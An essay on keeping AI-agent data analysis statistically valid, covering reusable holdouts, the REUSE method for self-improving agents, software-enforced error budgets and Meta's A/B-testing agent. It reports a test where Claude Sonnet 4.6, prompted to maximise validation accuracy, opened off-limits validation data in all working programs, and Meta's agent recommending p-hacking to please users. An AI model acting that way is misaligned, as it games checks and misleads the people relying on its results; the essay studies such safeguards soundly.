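Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a holdout that reveals less with each answer. They built on *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which had linked the problem to differential privacy, a way of adding noise so that answers barely depend on any one person's record. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

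1. The agent explores the training data freely and submits a question, such as how often a prediction rule is right.
2. The software computes the answer on the training data and on the holdout.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the software adds random noise, it returns the training answer. The agent learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, the software returns the holdout answer plus noise and deducts one from a budget.
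5. When the budget reaches zero, the software stops answering.

If a rule is right for 70% of the training data and 69.8% of the holdout, the agent gets back the 70% it already knew. If the rule is right for only 52% of the holdout, the agent gets back a number near 52%, and its budget shrinks. The agent therefore uses up its budget mainly when it has overfitted, meaning it has found a pattern peculiar to the training data.

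Dwork and colleagues prove that all the answers are probably close to the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, and the budget can grow nearly with its square. But the constants in the theorem are large. With 1,000 questions, a budget of ten and 95% confidence that every answer is within 10 percentage points of the truth, the theorem requires about 17 million records. Giving each question its own fresh portion of the data would take about 530,000. With a million questions, the reusable holdout needs about 28 million records, compared with 875 million for fresh portions. It may work with far less data in practice, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a study with 2,000 participants.

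The same paper suggests a simpler method: answer the agent only yes or no, and count the possible sequences of answers. Ten answers can form at most 1,024 sequences. Each sequence leads to the same next claim whatever the holdout contains, so an ordinary test of that claim is valid. Correcting for all 1,024 sequences covers whichever one occurs.

### Agents that reuse their benchmarks

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for agents that improve AI systems. In each round, the agent proposes several changes, tests them on a fixed benchmark and promotes the best one, which becomes the starting point for the next round. A promotion is false if the change does not improve performance on the wider population of tasks. False promotions can arise because the agent picks a candidate that scored best by luck, because it runs many rounds, or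 because earlier results on the same benchmark shaped the candidates.

Their method, REUSE, tells the agent only which candidate won, if any. Suppose the agent proposes K candidates per round and has made p promotions before round t. Those promotions could have happened in C(t − 1, p) × K^p ways, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose p of the earlier rounds. REUSE gives each comparison an error allowance of

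α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)].

Over all rounds, histories and candidates, the allowances add up to at most α. With α = 0.05, there is therefore at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement. The guarantee requires the benchmark to be a random sample of tasks that had no influence on the starting system or the development data. A public benchmark that was in the model's training data does not meet this condition. The agent must also receive no information from the benchmark except the decisions, so seeing the scores even once breaks the guarantee.

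With eight candidates per round, the allowance falls from 0.0016 in the first round to about one in 77 trillion in round 50, after three promotions. If a candidate and the current system disagree on 10% of 2,000 tasks, the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect grows from 2.7 to 5.7 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE by having a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, propose changes to a program that classifies forest cover. They ran each method 30 times for 200 rounds at each of two benchmark sizes and measured the true improvement on 50,000 separate examples.

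| Method | False promotions, 2,000 examples | True improvement (points) | False promotions, 10,000 examples | True improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the best scorer | 75 of about 390 | 7.04 | 71 of about 426 | 7.19 |
| Test each candidate at 0.05 | 4 of about 192 | 6.45 | 3 of about 243 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni over all comparisons | 0 of about 39 | 2.35 | 0 of about 195 | 6.90 |
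| REUSE | 0 of about 96 | 7.02 | 0 of about 177 | 7.19 |

REUSE made no false promotions and gave up almost no improvement. But Bonferroni also made none, although it does not account for candidates that depend on earlier results, so the experiment does not show that the extra correction was necessary. The correction also cannot explain why REUSE improved so much more than Bonferroni with 2,000 examples, because by the published formula with eight candidates, REUSE's threshold is stricter than Bonferroni's from the first promotion onwards. The gap must come from some other difference between the search loops, perhaps in how they used the development data.

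Promoting the best scorer also did about as well as REUSE overall, despite making dozens of false promotions. Those errors might not matter to an engineer who wants only a better classifier, but a scientist who published each promotion as a finding would be wrong nearly one time in five. Sun and colleagues also cite evidence that reuse often harms real benchmarks less than the worst-case theory predicts.

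### Enforcement by software

All these methods fail if the agent can open the holdout or skip a correction. A user can tell the agent not to, but it could still do so. An older approach is to have the tool enforce the rule. In *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016) built false discovery control into AWARE, a system for people who test hypotheses with a few clicks.

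Sargsyan does something similar for agents. A Haskell program runs the tests and tracks the error budget with LORD, the online rule whose thresholds rise after each discovery. The only function that returns a test's result also records the test and updates the budget, and the compiler rejects any program that skips this step. The Haskell program also writes a Python script before the agent writes any code. The script passes exploration data to the agent's code and freezes the result. It then loads a separate validation portion for each hypothesis and runs a test that the agent cannot change.

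In Sargsyan's simulation, 200 of the 2,000 hypotheses described real effects. Controlling false discoveries this way lowered power from 64% to 29%, so the system found about 58 real effects instead of 128, but it reduced the average number of false effects reported from about 90 to fewer than one.

An early version of the script shows that the choice of test matters as much as the correction for multiple comparisons. It compared classifiers with a t-test that treated 30 overlapping portions of the data as independent. Three of five proposed improvements to a wine classifier got p-values below 0.0001 and passed LORD's thresholds. A valid test on separate data gave those three improvements p-values between 0.125 and 1. When Sargsyan ran both tests on data with no real difference, the t-test rejected the null hypothesis 37% of the time and the valid test 4.9% of the time. On a larger dataset,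 with about 720 validation examples per hypothesis, the corrected system accepted all three real improvements and neither of the two false ones.

Sargsyan also tested whether agents would read off-limits validation data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code under two prompts that both gave the location of the validation file. With ordinary instructions, none of its 100 programs tried to open the file. When the prompt rewarded only validation accuracy and told the model to load any data it could find, all 99 working programs opened it. Sargsyan then ran the same programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the software had removed the file, and none of them could open it.

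The released system does not yet use this sandbox, which Sargsyan tested separately. A sandbox also can't hide public data that the agent can get from a software library. The agent could still make its method look good by comparing it with a weak baseline.

### What happened at Meta

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff analyse A/B tests. The language model chooses which procedures to run, and ordinary code computes every number. A report cannot go out unless each table and figure links to that code's output. This guards against invented numbers, but a user can still search through correctly computed results for a favourable one.

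In some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing days with unfavourable results. Daley and colleagues compare this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Some users asked for p-hacking directly, and one wrote, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" In a four-week test of a change that has no effect, the chance that at least one of the four calendar weeks is significant is 19%, and it is higher if any seven consecutive days count.

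Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, and for exclusions added or tests extended after someone saw the results. The paper doesn't report how often the audits find these practices or whether they have become rarer. An audit also comes after the user has seen the result, so it works only if someone can still stop a decision based on that result. Sargsyan's script prevents such choices, but it suits a narrow set of tasks, and Meta's staff ask for many kinds of analysis.

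### Does a fixed plan waste what agents are good at?

If a researcher must specify everything in advance, an agent seems to have little to do except run a script, yet much of its value comes from following up unexpected findings. At Meta, an agent traced a strange metric to double-counting on days when experiment versions changed. A preregistered plan would not have included that search, and nobody had written a procedure for it. The search took ten minutes, and Daley and colleagues estimate that the investigation would otherwise have stayed open for a day.

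Vaccaro discusses a related objection from economists who study language models as simulated people, who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to preregister, because nothing else now discourages a researcher from trying every version. This is convincing for selective reporting. But rerunning an experiment is still a safeguard when it produces new data, which an agent does not get by analysing the same file a hundred times.

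Separating exploration from confirmation is a better answer to the worry about flexibility. The agent can explore freely, as long as its report labels the results as leads. It then writes a plan for the best lead, and the software runs that plan on new or held-out data. Meta's auditors likewise let teams look anywhere when debugging, but hold that decisions to launch a product should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration the team fixed beforehand.

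A fixed plan can still allow for surprises. Vaccaro suggests staged plans with explicit rules, such as using harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. Long conditional plans are tedious for people to write. Agents make p-hacking easier, but they also make this kind of prespecification easier, because an agent can write the plan as code and run it on thousands of simulated datasets to check its false positive rate before the real data arrive.

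Separating the data used for exploration from the data used for confirmation is hardest when data are scarce. A laboratory with 40 patients may have too little statistical power even before it sets half of them aside, and researchers studying New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage increase can't repeat the event to get a second sample. If the agent has already searched all the data, the user should label the result exploratory.
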